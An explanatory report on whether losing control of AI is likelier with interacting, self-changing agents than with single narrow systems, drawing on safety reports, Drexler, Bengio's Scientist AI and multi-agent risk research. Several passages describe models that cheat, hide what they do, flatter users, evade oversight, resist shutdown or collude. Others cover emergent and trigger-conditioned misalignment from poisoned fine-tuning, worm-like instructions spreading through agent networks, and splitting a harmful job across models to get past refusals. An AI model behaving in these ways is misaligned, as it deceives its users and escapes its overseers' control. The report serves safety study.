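# Loss of control when AI systems interact and change: is the risk greater than with single specialised systems?

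## What does it mean to lose control of AI, and what exactly is claimed?

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop artificial intelligence (AI) systems. California's Senate Bill 53 and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act both oblige developers to assess and reduce such risks. Many people think the size of the risk depends on the type of system. A group of AI systems that interact and modify themselves as they run seems much harder to control than a program that does one job. This view is plausible but vague, because it combines several differences between systems into one comparison and because people use "loss of control" for events of very different scale.

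### Where the threshold lies

The definition above follows *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly created in August 2025. The panel published the definition in September 2026 with a brief on an attack from that July. Agents of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

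The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition. It reviews the evidence on general-purpose AI, with contributions from over 100 experts, and is part of a series mandated by the countries at the AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England. According to a summary by ASIS, an association of security professionals, the report defines loss of control as at least one AI system operating beyond anyone's control, when regaining control can be expensive or even impossible. Suppose a company's engineers can stop its agents nine times out of ten. They do not control the agents reliably, so by the panel's definition the company already has a loss of control. By the Safety Report's definition it probably does not, since the engineers can still usually stop the agents.

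Journalists often use an even lower threshold. In November 2026, the Hindustan Times described loss-of-control incidents as cases in which an AI system acts outside its intended rules, goals or oversight in a way that makes it difficult for operators to stop, steer or reverse what it does. The article cites the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British organisation that tracks reported incidents. The centre counted 11.3 incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026, or about 340 in total, compared with an earlier peak of 10.5 a day in March. These counts include incidents far less serious than AI escaping all human control. Part of the rise may also be due to closer attention, since the centre relies on reports.

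Experts differ on whether the July attack counts as loss of control. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the newspaper's conference that "significant loss of control events" are already happening, citing the attack as his example. The UN panel, in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, calls the attack a warning of one possible route to loss of control and discusses "severe loss of control" as a future possibility. Depending on the definition, a person can therefore maintain in good faith that loss of control happens every day or that it has never happened.

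People can lose control of AI suddenly or gradually. In a sudden loss, systems act against their instructions and nobody can stop them. The usual example is an agent that breaks out of a test environment. In a gradual loss, people hand decisions over to AI systems, often for good reasons, until they cannot take them back. McKee (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, thinks the gradual route deserves more attention. He argues that organisations give control away "one delegation at a time" because nobody in them is in a position to refuse. By his definition, control requires a person who can notice that something is seriously wrong, contest the decision, halt the system and reverse course. That person must also stand to lose something by failing to act.

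In a gradual loss of control, people become less able to reverse their reliance on AI. A hospital that lets a program draw up its staff rota can switch the program off at any time. But if the hospital has since dismissed everyone who knew how to draw up a rota, switching the program off would leave no one able to do the job, even though the program never disobeyed.

### Three conditions for a sudden loss

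Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, names three conditions that could together cause people to lose control of a system: "a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it." Alignment is the degree to which a system pursues what its developers or users intend, so a misaligned goal is one they did not intend.

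This first condition separates loss of control from ordinary malfunction. In passages of its brief that appear in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the panel contrasts a system that answers wrongly because it lacks knowledge with one whose actions consistently work together towards a goal that conflicts with the user's. Greater competence reduces wrong answers but can make a conflicting goal more dangerous, because a better planner pursues it more effectively.

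*International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a post on the law firm blog Inside Privacy, lists the capabilities that matter in the Safety Report's scenarios: evading oversight, executing long-term plans and resisting shutdown. The environment is everything around the system that lets it act on its goal, such as a network connection, a stored password or a monitor that nobody reads. Even a highly capable agent with bad intentions can do little on a computer that is not connected to anything.

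Bengio says that the three conditions could lead to loss of control. He leaves open whether they necessarily would, and whether something else could. The hospital in the example lost control of its rota without any misaligned goal.

His list also includes no condition on the number of systems. One agent can meet all three conditions alone, hence the standing objection to the claim about interacting systems that a single capable agent is dangerous enough. Interaction can add to the risk only by making one of the conditions easier to meet. Agents might share passwords, which would widen what their environment allows. They might divide up a job too big for any one of them, or settle together on a goal that nobody gave them. Likewise, change after testing can add to the risk only by giving a system new abilities, new access or a goal that its testers never saw.

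### The kinds of system

A specialised, or narrow, system can do only one kind of task. For example, a program that reads number plates at a car park cannot write an email. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, even if its owner deploys it for only one. The model behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT can translate a letter, plan a meal and correct a spreadsheet formula.

A general-purpose model that a company puts to a single use is easy to confuse with a system that can do only one thing. A bank may instruct its customer-service assistant to discuss only accounts, but the underlying model can still write poems or software, and a determined customer may get it to. This matters for the claim because much of what companies sell as specialised AI is like the bank's assistant, limited by its instructions, and so lacks whatever safety comes from being unable to do other things.

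An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, with little human direction between steps. According to notes published by Onmanorama (2026), an Indian news site, the UN panel's July 2026 report similarly defines an agent as a system that can plan and act autonomously towards goals with the tools at its disposal. *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), a UN News article on Global Issues, contrasts agents with chatbots, which respond to questions or instructions. If someone asks about trains to Vienna, a chatbot gives an answer, whereas an agent might compare the timetables, buy the ticket and enter the journey in a calendar.

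A multi-agent system is two or more agents whose actions affect one another, whether or not anyone designed the system. If a buyer's shopping agent haggles with a seller's sales agent, the two form a multi-agent system, even if their owners have never met.

Self-modification is a change that a system makes to its own weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model responds), memory, tools or code. In a mild case, an assistant saves a note that its user is vegetarian, and the note changes which dinners it later suggests. A self-evolving system is one or more agents that keep changing through their own experience or through selection among variants.

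### The claim, written out

In these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. People control an AI system to the extent that they can foresee what it will do, limit what it can affect, and stop it.
2. A single specialised system makes this fairly easy. It has few abilities, testers can cover most of them, and the system that they tested is the system that runs.
3. When systems interact, the group may behave in ways that do not show when testers examine its members one at a time, and a fault in one member can spread to others.
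4. When systems change after testing, the test results describe a system that no longer exists.
5. Therefore loss of control is more likely with systems that interact and change than with a single specialised system.

The conclusion compares two risks, so it could hold whether both are tiny or both are alarming. Premise 3 is the least secure of the four because it states only what interaction may do. Interaction may also have the opposite effect, for example when one system watches another and raises the alarm. Premise 4 is not enough either, since a system that changes could in principle become safer. The argument therefore also needs evidence that the harmful effects usually outweigh the helpful ones.

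### Four differences at once

The larger difficulty is that the conclusion compares systems that differ in four features. The "single specialised" system that people have in mind differs from the "interacting and changing" one in how general it is, how freely it acts without a person's approval, whether it interacts with other systems, and whether it changes after testing. Four typical systems show how these features combine.

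| System | Generality | Freedom to act | Interaction | Change after testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | One game | Chooses moves and nothing else | Only with an opponent, on the board | None until the next release |
| Pricing program | One task | Sets prices, often with nobody approving each one | With rivals' programs, through the market | Often, if it keeps learning from sales |
| Lone coding agent | Many tasks | Edits files and runs commands over many steps | None | Little; it may keep notes, but its weights stay the same |
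| Self-improving group of agents | Many tasks | Wide | Constant | Constant |

The chess engine and the self-improving group differ in every column, so comparing them makes the claim look obvious. The pricing program and the coding agent are mixed cases. A pricing program is about as narrow as a chess engine, but it interacts and may keep changing. A coding agent is general and has a good deal of freedom, even though it works alone.

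A little notation makes the point exact. Let R(g, f, i, c) stand for the risk of losing control, where generality, freedom, interaction and change each take the value 0 (low) or 1 (high). There are sixteen combinations. The everyday version of the claim compares two of them:

R(1, 1, 1, 1) > R(0, 0, 0, 0).

Hardly anyone would dispute this. But it could be true even if interaction made no difference at all, or lowered the risk somewhat, so long as generality and freedom raised it enough. The version worth testing is that interaction adds risk by itself:

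R(g, f, 1, c) > R(g, f, 0, c),

with the same g, f and c on both sides, and likewise for change. Even this inequality may hold in some settings and fail in others. Pricing programs that push one another's prices up would show an effect of interaction among narrow systems, and the effect among general-purpose agents could be larger, smaller or of another kind.

To test the claim, a researcher must therefore vary one feature and hold the others fixed. For interaction, that means giving the same model the same tools and task, once alone and once in a group. Without the lone run, called the single-agent baseline, a group's failure can't be attributed to interaction. The two runs should also use similar amounts of computing, since ten agents use roughly ten times as much as one and might go wrong more often for that reason alone. For change after testing, the researcher can compare a copy of an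 agent that keeps its memories with a frozen copy. Generality is the hardest feature to isolate, because nobody can make a chess engine general without changing other things about it.

A fair comparison of interacting and single systems also holds training fixed. If badly trained agents fail in a group and well-trained ones behave when alone, training alone may explain the difference. The economist Daron Acemoglu, in The Korea Times' *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (2026), traces the security breaches of 2026 to laboratories that use reinforcement learning (training by reward) to push models towards crude measures such as user approval or test scores. Models trained this way cheat, hide what they do and flatter their users. Acemoglu sees no "compelling evidence" that models will escape human control if their makers train and monitor them better, and he recommends narrow applications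 for particular fields, with carefully calibrated measures. The claim would support the same advice, though he rejects the fear behind it. He makes his argument in an opinion essay, without experimental evidence, and it depends heavily on makers improving their training and monitoring.

### How likely experts think it is

The Safety Report came out in February 2026, five months before the attack on Hugging Face. According to AI Governance Tracker's online digest, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the report judged that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities for a full loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. ASIS's account of the report describes a split among experts about the future, with some calling loss of control implausible and others considering it likely enough to take seriously.

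The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which wrote after the attack, also gives no probability or date. It does not predict severe loss of control, but it does not treat its uncertainty as a sign that systems will stay controllable. It adds that stopping the July agents does not guarantee that people will keep control of more capable ones. Because Bengio helps to lead both bodies, their agreement is weaker support than agreement between two unconnected reviews would be.

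In a post quoted by the Hindustan Times, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. This is a personal estimate, and it concerns an outcome far worse than loss of control as either body defines it.

None of these judgements compares a group of agents with a single agent. In the notes that Onmanorama published, the UN panel says only that "novel risks may arise from interactions between multiple agents."

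## Why would a system confined to one task be easier to keep under control?

The argument about interacting systems compares them with a single specialised system, and its second premise is that such a system is fairly easy to control. Five reasons support this premise. A specialised system can take few actions, contains no model of the people who run it, and makes no plans beyond its task. Testers can check it on the kind of input it will receive. It also has no means of resisting being switched off.

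A specialised system can be very good at its job. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts that shape from the sequence of amino acids. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on AI risk, uses AlphaFold as an example of a program that outperforms humans in one domain although nobody would call it a general intelligence.

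### Five reasons, tried on one program

AlphaFold can only return a list of coordinates for a protein's atoms, with estimates of how reliable they are. It cannot send an email or order chemicals. A wrong prediction may waste months of a chemist's work, but only if the chemist decides to rely on it. Other specialised systems can do more. Driving software steers a heavy vehicle through traffic, even though it can do nothing else. So what a program can do depends on what engineers connect it to as well as on how specialised it is.

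To deceive or outmanoeuvre its operators, a system would need some internal picture of what they know and how they will react. The sharpest difference between AlphaFold and a language model is probably how much they can learn about people from their training data. AlphaFold learned from protein sequences and measured structures, which contain nothing about its engineers, while a language model learns from text that people wrote, much of it about people and some of it about how people test AI.

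AlphaFold also makes no plans and stops once it has computed a shape. A chess engine does plan, often many moves ahead, but it considers only positions on a board, so it can't plan to stop its owner from switching it off.

Nobody can test AlphaFold on every input. There are twenty standard amino acids, so a chain of only 100 has 20¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10¹³⁰. But every input is of the same type, and testers can score every output in the same way, by comparing it with a shape measured in a laboratory. Good scores don't guarantee a correct answer for an unusual protein, but testers know in advance what kind of mistake to expect, because the worst that AlphaFold can return is a wrong shape. With a general-purpose model, they can't list the requests users will make or the ways the answers might go wrong.

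The last reason, that the program can't resist being switched off, follows largely from the others. To resist, a program would need an action it could take, a representation of the people who could switch it off, and a plan that depends on staying on. AlphaFold has none of these. But the five reasons offer little protection against a gradual loss of control, since a drug company that built its research around AlphaFold's predictions might no longer be able to do without them.

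None of the five requires the program to have good aims. If they hold, people can keep control of a system without first solving the alignment problem, which is much of the appeal of narrow AI.

### Drexler's bounded services

One worry about narrow AI is that a system such as a protein predictor does only one of the thousands of things people want from AI. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019) proposes that a large collection of AI services, each with a bounded task, could provide very broad capability without any single agent that pursues goals of its own. He gives language translation as an example of a safe service that might reach superhuman quality.

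The collection becomes general because one of its services is developing new services. Suppose a clinic needs a program to read a new type of scan. One system might gather example images, another might train a model on them, and a third might test the result, while people decide what to build and whether it is good enough. Each job ends when its product is ready. Drexler expects AI to speed up AI research in the same distributed way. On this view, AI can improve without an agent that rewrites itself, and agents are just one product that the services can supply.

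Drexler limits a system's task but not its knowledge. A translation system works better if it knows a lot about the world, and he holds that it can have this knowledge and still focus safely on translating. His services can therefore fail one of the five tests, because a well-informed translator might contain a detailed model of people. He relies on the other four, above all on bounded goals and limits on the resources and information each service receives.

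He acknowledges in his summary that the options the services model offers "mitigate but do not solve" the problem of controlling general AI agents. He also warns that services could help someone build a dangerous agent or put powerful tools in the hands of bad actors, and he calls for further study of how to keep agent-like behaviour from emerging. Developers could organise general capability in the way he describes, but it remains open whether they will, and whether a collection of bounded services would itself stay bounded.

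Since 2019 much of the progress in AI has come from single models with broad training, which companies adapt to many services. This is compatible with Drexler's definition of a service, which depends on what the service does, not how it works inside. But if one general-purpose model provides both the translation and the scan reading, something other than a lack of ability has to keep it within the bounds of each task.

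### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, divide agency into three parts, each a matter of degree: affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others) and intelligence (knowledge and the ability to reason with it). They claim that a system needs all three to be dangerous in the way they fear, so taking away any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control. Bengio would remove the system's goals. A chess engine does have a goal, which is to win, but it has very few affordances and knows only chess.

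Their proposal, Scientist AI, would keep the intelligence, drop the goals and restrict the affordances to answering questions with probabilities. It has two components. A world model produces theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine uses those theories to estimate how likely an answer is. The weight of a theory T given data D follows Bayes' rule:

P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) × P(T).

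The first factor on the right measures how well the theory fits the data. The second, the prior, shrinks exponentially with the number of bits needed to write the theory down, so simpler theories get more weight. If each extra bit halves the prior, a theory ten bits longer than its rival starts with about a thousandth of the rival's weight.

The inference machine then takes a weighted average of the theories' predictions. Suppose one theory of a drug has a weight of 0.7 and predicts a 0.9 chance that the drug works, while another has a weight of 0.3 and predicts a 0.2 chance. The answer is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. A chatbot whose training rewarded pleasing answers might tell a hopeful patient that the drug works. Scientist AI should return 0.69 whoever asks, because its training objective has only one correct answer, which leaves no room to tailor the reply to the listener. A forecast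 can still change what it forecasts, as when a prediction about an election influences voters. The plan deals with this by asking about an imagined world in which Scientist AI does not exist.

The proposal is a research plan, and its main safety property applies to an ideal version of the system. The single correct answer exists at the exact optimum of training, which a real neural network only approximates. Bengio and his co-authors expect more computing power to bring the network closer, but they have not shown that the remaining errors would be harmless. Their short-term version, a filter that blocks risky actions by other AI systems, starts from an existing language model, so it would lack the guarantees they hope to get by training a new system from scratch.

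Neither proposal quite defends narrow AI, since Scientist AI is meant to answer any question. Bengio and colleagues are more guarded about agents confined to one field, such as driving. They say that limiting ability cannot remove the risk entirely but might make it small enough to accept, and that narrow systems could collude.

### A specialised system can still do great harm

A program can contribute to a catastrophe without being generally intelligent. Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* sorts several dozen scenarios by how powerful the AI is and whose agency causes the harm. The scenarios for the narrow AI of the time include an accident in critical infrastructure and the use of AI in dangerous biotechnology. Those for slightly more advanced systems include a wrong command to a robot army and swarms of small armed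 drones.

In most of these disasters, control in this report's sense is never lost. In the classification, the infrastructure accident and the wrong command count as human error, while the drone swarm, which does what its owners intend, counts as terror. Better engineering, policing and arms control might prevent such events, but methods for restraining a rebellious superintelligence would be of little use. Turchin and Denkenberger similarly observe that narrow AI depends mainly on humans.

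Their scenario of a computer virus with some narrow AI is harder to dismiss. Such a virus could find weaknesses in software, write convincing emails to trick people into installing it, and adapt to many kinds of device. Its makers might release it as a weapon and then be unable to call it back. People could no longer reliably constrain or stop it, so by the UN panel's definition they would have lost control of a fairly narrow system. The virus fails two of the five tests, because it can act on other people's machines and its one skill is getting past defences. A narrow task gives no safety if it involves spreading or breaking in. Programs with harmless tasks can also cause accidents when they interact, as trading software has done.

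### Many narrow products contain general models

The bank's customer-service assistant is limited to one task only by its instructions, and four of the five reasons don't apply to the general-purpose model inside it. The model has learned a great deal about people, it can plan, nobody can list the mistakes it might make, and it may be able to do far more than the job requires if the bank gives it tools. The remaining reason, that the system can be switched off, is likely to apply because the bank controls the switch.

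Developers can build AI systems with limited abilities, either by training on data for one task or by distilling a general model, which means training a smaller model to reproduce what the large one does on that task alone. How much this helps with control depends on which abilities the system lacks. Nintil points out that a system that isn't fully general, and can't write a poem or fold clothes, could still be dangerous as long as it could plan and had the other skills needed to compete for resources. A bank that wants a safer assistant should therefore check whether the model can plan or write software.

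### Training a general model on one task

The bank could also fine-tune a general model, which means training it further on banking conversations. Experiments since 2025 show that fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour far outside the task, so it does not necessarily make the model narrower.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on programming requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The users in these examples had not asked for flawed code, and the answers gave no warning. When the researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, some replies recommended violence as a way to make quick money or praised Nazis, although the training examples contained nothing of the kind. The team named the effect emergent misalignment.

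The rate depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) gives it as 20 per cent on eight questions that Betley's team chose afterwards because they brought out interesting behaviour, and 6 per cent on 48 questions that the team had fixed beforehand. The lower figure is the better guide to how common the effect was. A model fine-tuned on secure code did not show the effect, so the flawed answers seem to have caused it, rather than fine-tuning itself.

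Schreiber and Goldstein found the effect again in GPT-4o. They then trained twelve open models, which anyone can download, twice each. Only two became broadly misaligned both times, and each had more than 200 billion weights. Three others became broadly misaligned once.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, also found the effect in smaller models, of 14 to 32 billion weights, trained on bad advice about medicine, money and extreme sports as well as on insecure code. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the average training prompt in the original model's internal representation. The nearer a prompt was, the more harmful the answer tended to be after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Rewriting the training examples in a different format while keeping their content cut the misalignment rate by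 52.5 per cent on average. The misalignment therefore spreads in a pattern, though the evidence rests on scores from an AI judge that agreed only moderately with human raters.

Other work gives reasons both to trust and to doubt the effect. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on thirteen harmful datasets. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained controls on the same prompts with harmless answers, and these showed almost no misalignment. This strengthens the case that harmful answers cause the effect, although they trained each model on each dataset only once. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment and protect the model against further bad training. But the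 safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again.

A model trained on harmful examples that concern only money can learn to be harmful in general. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Soligo and colleagues, who found that models reach the general solution more easily than the narrow one. Roughly, "give harmful answers" may be simpler to learn than "give harmful answers about money and good ones about everything else." Zhang's team varied the learning schedule to find a model that learned the task equally well with less spread of harmful behaviour to other topics, but saw no meaningful improvement. They also found that training on the most popular human-written answers from a chemistry forum caused some broad misalignment, though less than training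 on the most unpopular ones. That fits poorly with the clean controls of Domingues and colleagues, so it remains unclear how safe ordinary, well-meant fine-tuning is.

Developers can reduce the problem by stopping training earlier. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, an earlier copy had learned at least 90 per cent of the task and showed no significant misalignment. But a clean test result may be misleading, because one of the early copies did about as badly as the fully trained model under prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour.

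Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, show how a model can pass an ordinary test and still misbehave. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of them for poisoned fish dishes and the rest harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. In another experiment they mixed one part insecure code with four parts ordinary helpful conversation. The share of misaligned answers to standard questions stayed below 0.4 per cent, but it reached 22.3 per cent when the instructions asked for a format resembling the code. A bank that accidentally mixed some bad examples into its training data might test the assistant on everyday questions and find nothing wrong.

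The experiments mostly use deliberately harmful data and measure a model's written answers to questions. They do not show people losing control of an agent. They also concern general models. If AlphaFold were trained on wrong structures, it would predict wrong structures, but it has no wider behaviour for the training to affect. The findings are therefore evidence against fine-tuning as a way to confine a system, but they do not weaken the case for systems with limited abilities.

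### The pressure to turn tools into agents

Even if narrow tools are safe, their owners may turn them into agents. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that owners tend to do this for economic reasons. A program that only gives advice has to wait for a person to act on it, so a company that lets its program act directly will be faster than rivals that don't. Turchin and Denkenberger cite his essay when warning that supposedly passive systems could develop some agency. Bengio and colleagues likewise think that commercial and military competition selects for more autonomous AI.

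Turning a question-answering system into an agent can be technically simple. Someone asks the system what an agent would do next to reach a goal, has another program carry out the answer, reports the result back and asks again. Bengio and colleagues describe this loop as a way of misusing their own Scientist AI, and propose filters, security measures and laws against it.

Drexler disagrees with Branwen about the incentives. He argues that agents with general intelligence offer no compelling value over a good set of services, and that competition gives people little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI. So far Branwen looks closer to right about the demand for general agents, since leading companies have made them a main product. But Drexler could still be right about strategic decisions, because letting an agent edit code for an afternoon is different from letting it choose what the company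 will make.

The loop works only with a system that can propose a next step. AlphaFold can't do this, because it would return only the shape of a protein or an error. A general-purpose agent could use AlphaFold as a tool, but the agent would do the planning and pose most of the danger. Economic pressure is therefore a reason to expect people to replace narrow systems with general ones, or to build general ones around them, but it does not make a narrow system harder to control while it stays narrow.

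### Limits on ability, permissions and instructions

Suppose the hospital is choosing a new program for its staff rota. One supplier offers software that can only assign shifts. Another offers a general-purpose model on a computer with no network connection, where it can access only the staff list. A third connects the same model to the hospital's email and records, and instructs it to do nothing but draw up rotas.

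All five reasons apply to the shift software because it lacks the abilities it would need to cause any other kind of trouble. Even if the hospital changes its instructions or connects it to the network by mistake, it can't write an email.

The isolated model has limited permissions, so it can take few actions, and staff can shut it down. These are two of the reasons a single-task system would be easier to control, but the others do not apply because the model still knows about people and can still plan. It also stays confined only while its restrictions have no gaps and nobody loosens them. Bengio and colleagues note that even a system in a closed computer environment can affect the world through the people who read its output.

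With the third product, the hospital depends on the model following its instructions. It therefore depends on alignment, which narrow systems were supposed to make unnecessary. The emergent misalignment experiments suggest that further training on rotas would not reliably change this. The case for narrow AI therefore supports limits on ability, partly supports limits on permissions, and gives almost no support to limits that exist only in a model's instructions.

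## How can parts that are each safe make an unsafe whole?

A group of AI systems can cause harm even if every member passes its tests and does what its owner wants. The third premise of the argument about interacting systems depends on this possibility. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) identifies specific ways such groups can fail and the causes of those failures. More than 40 authors from universities, AI companies and research institutes wrote the report for the Cooperative AI Foundation.

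### Three failures and seven risk factors

The report sorts failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal choose actions that don't fit together. In conflict, agents with different goals miss an outcome that would have been better for some and worse for none. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as when sellers' programs keep prices high.

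A small experiment in the report shows how agents can miscoordinate even when each follows a rule that would work if everyone followed it. The researchers fine-tuned one GPT-3.5 model on American driving conventions, under which drivers pull to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian conventions, under which they pull to the left. Together the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this fine-tuning failed in 2 of 40.

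Hammond and colleagues then list seven factors that can lead to these failures:

- Information asymmetries: an agent may know something that the others do not, and may gain by hiding it.
- Network effects: a small change in the agents, or in who is connected to whom, can greatly change how the whole group behaves.
- Selection pressures: training, and the choices of the people who buy and deploy agents, can favour traits such as aggression or deceit.
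- Destabilising dynamics: agents that adapt to one another can set off feedback loops.
- Commitment and trust: agents that cannot make believable promises miss chances to cooperate, but the power to make them also allows believable threats.
- Emergent agency: a group may have abilities or goals that none of its members has.
- Multi-agent security: groups of agents make new kinds of attack possible and give attackers more places to strike.

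The report leaves out risks that a single agent would pose in much the same way, and it barely covers the benefits of having many agents. It can therefore support the claim that interaction may do harm, but not that the harm usually outweighs the benefits. Four of the mechanisms are simple enough to work through with numbers.

### Conflicting incentives

Hammond and colleagues give a low-stakes example of conflict in which an AI assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town, so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. Suppose ten people have such assistants. An extra booking is worth 1 to the person who makes it, but it causes a total loss of 3, through lost tables and higher prices, which the ten share equally. The person who books gains 1 and loses 0.3, so they are 0.7 better off whatever the other nine do, and each assistant therefore makes the booking. When all ten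 do so, each person gains 1 but loses ten shares of 0.3, which leaves everyone 2 worse off than if nobody had booked.

In general, with n agents, a private benefit b and a total cost c, an agent gains by going ahead if b is greater than c/n, while the group loses if b is less than c. The trouble arises when

c/n < b < c.

The outcome depends on the number of agents. If only two people have assistants and an extra booking still costs 3, each person bears 1.5, which is more than the benefit of 1, so both assistants hold back. With four or more people, each share is below 1 and every assistant books. A tester who tried the assistants only in pairs would never see them make the extra bookings.

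All ten assistants are aligned, since each does what its user wants. Hammond and colleagues conclude that alignment is not enough, because even capable agents with very similar goals can cause disastrous results. More intelligent assistants might see that an agreement would benefit everyone, but they would still need a way to enforce it. A fee of more than 0.7 for each extra booking would solve the problem if somebody had the authority to charge all ten.

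Language models do not reliably manage shared resources without such help. In GovSim, a benchmark the report cites, the most advanced of 15 models kept a resource such as a fishing lake from collapsing in only 54 per cent of cases.

### The spread of errors

Suppose an agent that has picked up an error passes it to ten others, and each adopts it with probability p. One case then leads to 10p new cases on average. At p = 0.05 that is half a case, so the outbreak shrinks at every step and the total comes to

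1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2.

At p = 0.2, one case leads to two, two lead to four, and the tenth step adds 1,024 cases. The threshold is p = 0.1, where each case leads to exactly one more.

A tester who examined a single agent might find that it accepts a false message one time in twenty, or one time in five. Either rate might pass as a tolerable fault in a system that works alone. But if each agent passes its errors to ten others, the higher rate produces two new cases for every old one. The lower rate does the same if each agent passes its errors to forty others, so errors can start to multiply in a group without any agent getting worse. This is a practical concern because Hammond and colleagues expect networks of AI agents to be larger, faster and more densely connected than networks of people.

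The calculation assumes that every message reaches an agent that has not yet received the error, which soon stops being true in a small group. It also gives only an average outcome. Even at p = 0.2, about 16 per cent of outbreaks die out by themselves, so a tester who planted one error and saw it disappear could wrongly conclude that the group was safe. Agents that check what they receive can lower p, and a modest reduction may be enough to stop an outbreak.

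Errors can also build up along a chain. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and tested after each rewrite how many factual questions the model could answer from the text. The share of correct answers fell from about 96 per cent to under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite. If the loss was even, each rewrite kept about 94 per cent of the remaining correct answers, so a check on one rewrite would have found little wrong. But a single model did all the rewriting, so the experiment is evidence about repeated processing and does not show that several agents do worse than one agent that handles the same text eight times.

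An attacker can also deliberately write an instruction for each agent to carry out and pass on, much as a computer worm copies itself. The report cites work in which one doctored image spread through a network of up to a million agents, and the number of steps needed grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. Repeated doubling follows the same pattern, since twenty doublings turn one case into about a million.

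### Copies that fail together

Suppose 100 hospitals each use a program to draw up the staff rota, and each program has a 1 per cent chance of failing on any day. On average, one hospital a day has no rota, and its neighbours lend it staff. If the failures are independent, ten or more programs will fail on the same day about once every 36,000 years.

Now suppose that all 100 programs are copies of one model and fail on the same inputs, such as a public holiday that the model misreads. The average is still one failure a day, but all 100 programs now fail together about once in 100 days, when no hospital has a neighbour with staff to lend. Even if only a tenth of each program's failures come from a shared cause, that cause will make all 100 fail together about once in 1,000 days, or roughly every three years. Tests on a single program would show the same 1 per cent failure rate whether or not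 its failures were shared with the others.

Hammond and colleagues think many agents will share a few underlying models, because the most advanced models cost so much to train. Models from different companies may also share weaknesses, since their training data overlap. Hammond and colleagues recommend making agents more varied and releasing updates gradually.

Variety can make coordination harder, however. In the driving experiment, models with different training obstructed each other far more often than models with the same training. Copies coordinate more easily but are more likely to fail together, so a company that replaces half of its agents with another firm's model may reduce the risk of joint failure but make coordination harder. Copies are also poor at checking each other's work, since a copy may overlook a mistake that it would have made itself.

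### Combined capability

Suppose a task has four steps, and each of four agents can do a different step with a 95 per cent chance of success but cannot do the other three. No agent can finish the task alone, but together they have a 0.95⁴, or about 81 per cent, chance of finishing it. Hammond and colleagues give the example of three narrow systems, one that plans research, one that predicts the properties of molecules and one that synthesises chemicals. If someone connected them in a loop that designs, makes and tests compounds, the combined system might be able to develop dangerous new chemicals, although testing each system alone would not reveal that ability.

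Agents can combine their access just as they can combine their skills. A hospital might let one agent read patients' records but give it no network connection, and let another send email but keep it away from the records. Neither agent can leak a patient's history alone, but they can do so together if they can exchange messages.

A group may even be able to plan when none of its members can. A common reinforcement learning design called actor-critic has two parts. The critic estimates how much reward a situation will eventually lead to, but takes no action. The actor chooses actions based only on its current score. When the critic supplies that score, the two together can learn to accept a small loss now for a larger gain later. Hammond and colleagues use this as an analogy for what larger groups might do. This matters for the case for narrow AI, which rests partly on the fact that a program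 like AlphaFold makes no plans.

An attacker can deliberately combine models by dividing a harmful job between a capable one that refuses openly harmful requests and a weaker one that refuses very little.

Combined capability challenges the idea of bounded services more than the other three mechanisms do, because it can undo the limits that made each system safe. The others can make a collection of narrow systems wasteful, error-prone or fragile.

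### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is an AGI, rather than as the one very capable system people usually imagine. The paper defines AGI as a system that can perform any task that humans can routinely perform. Its five authors are all at Google DeepMind, and two of them also contributed to the report by Hammond and colleagues, so the two works are not fully independent.

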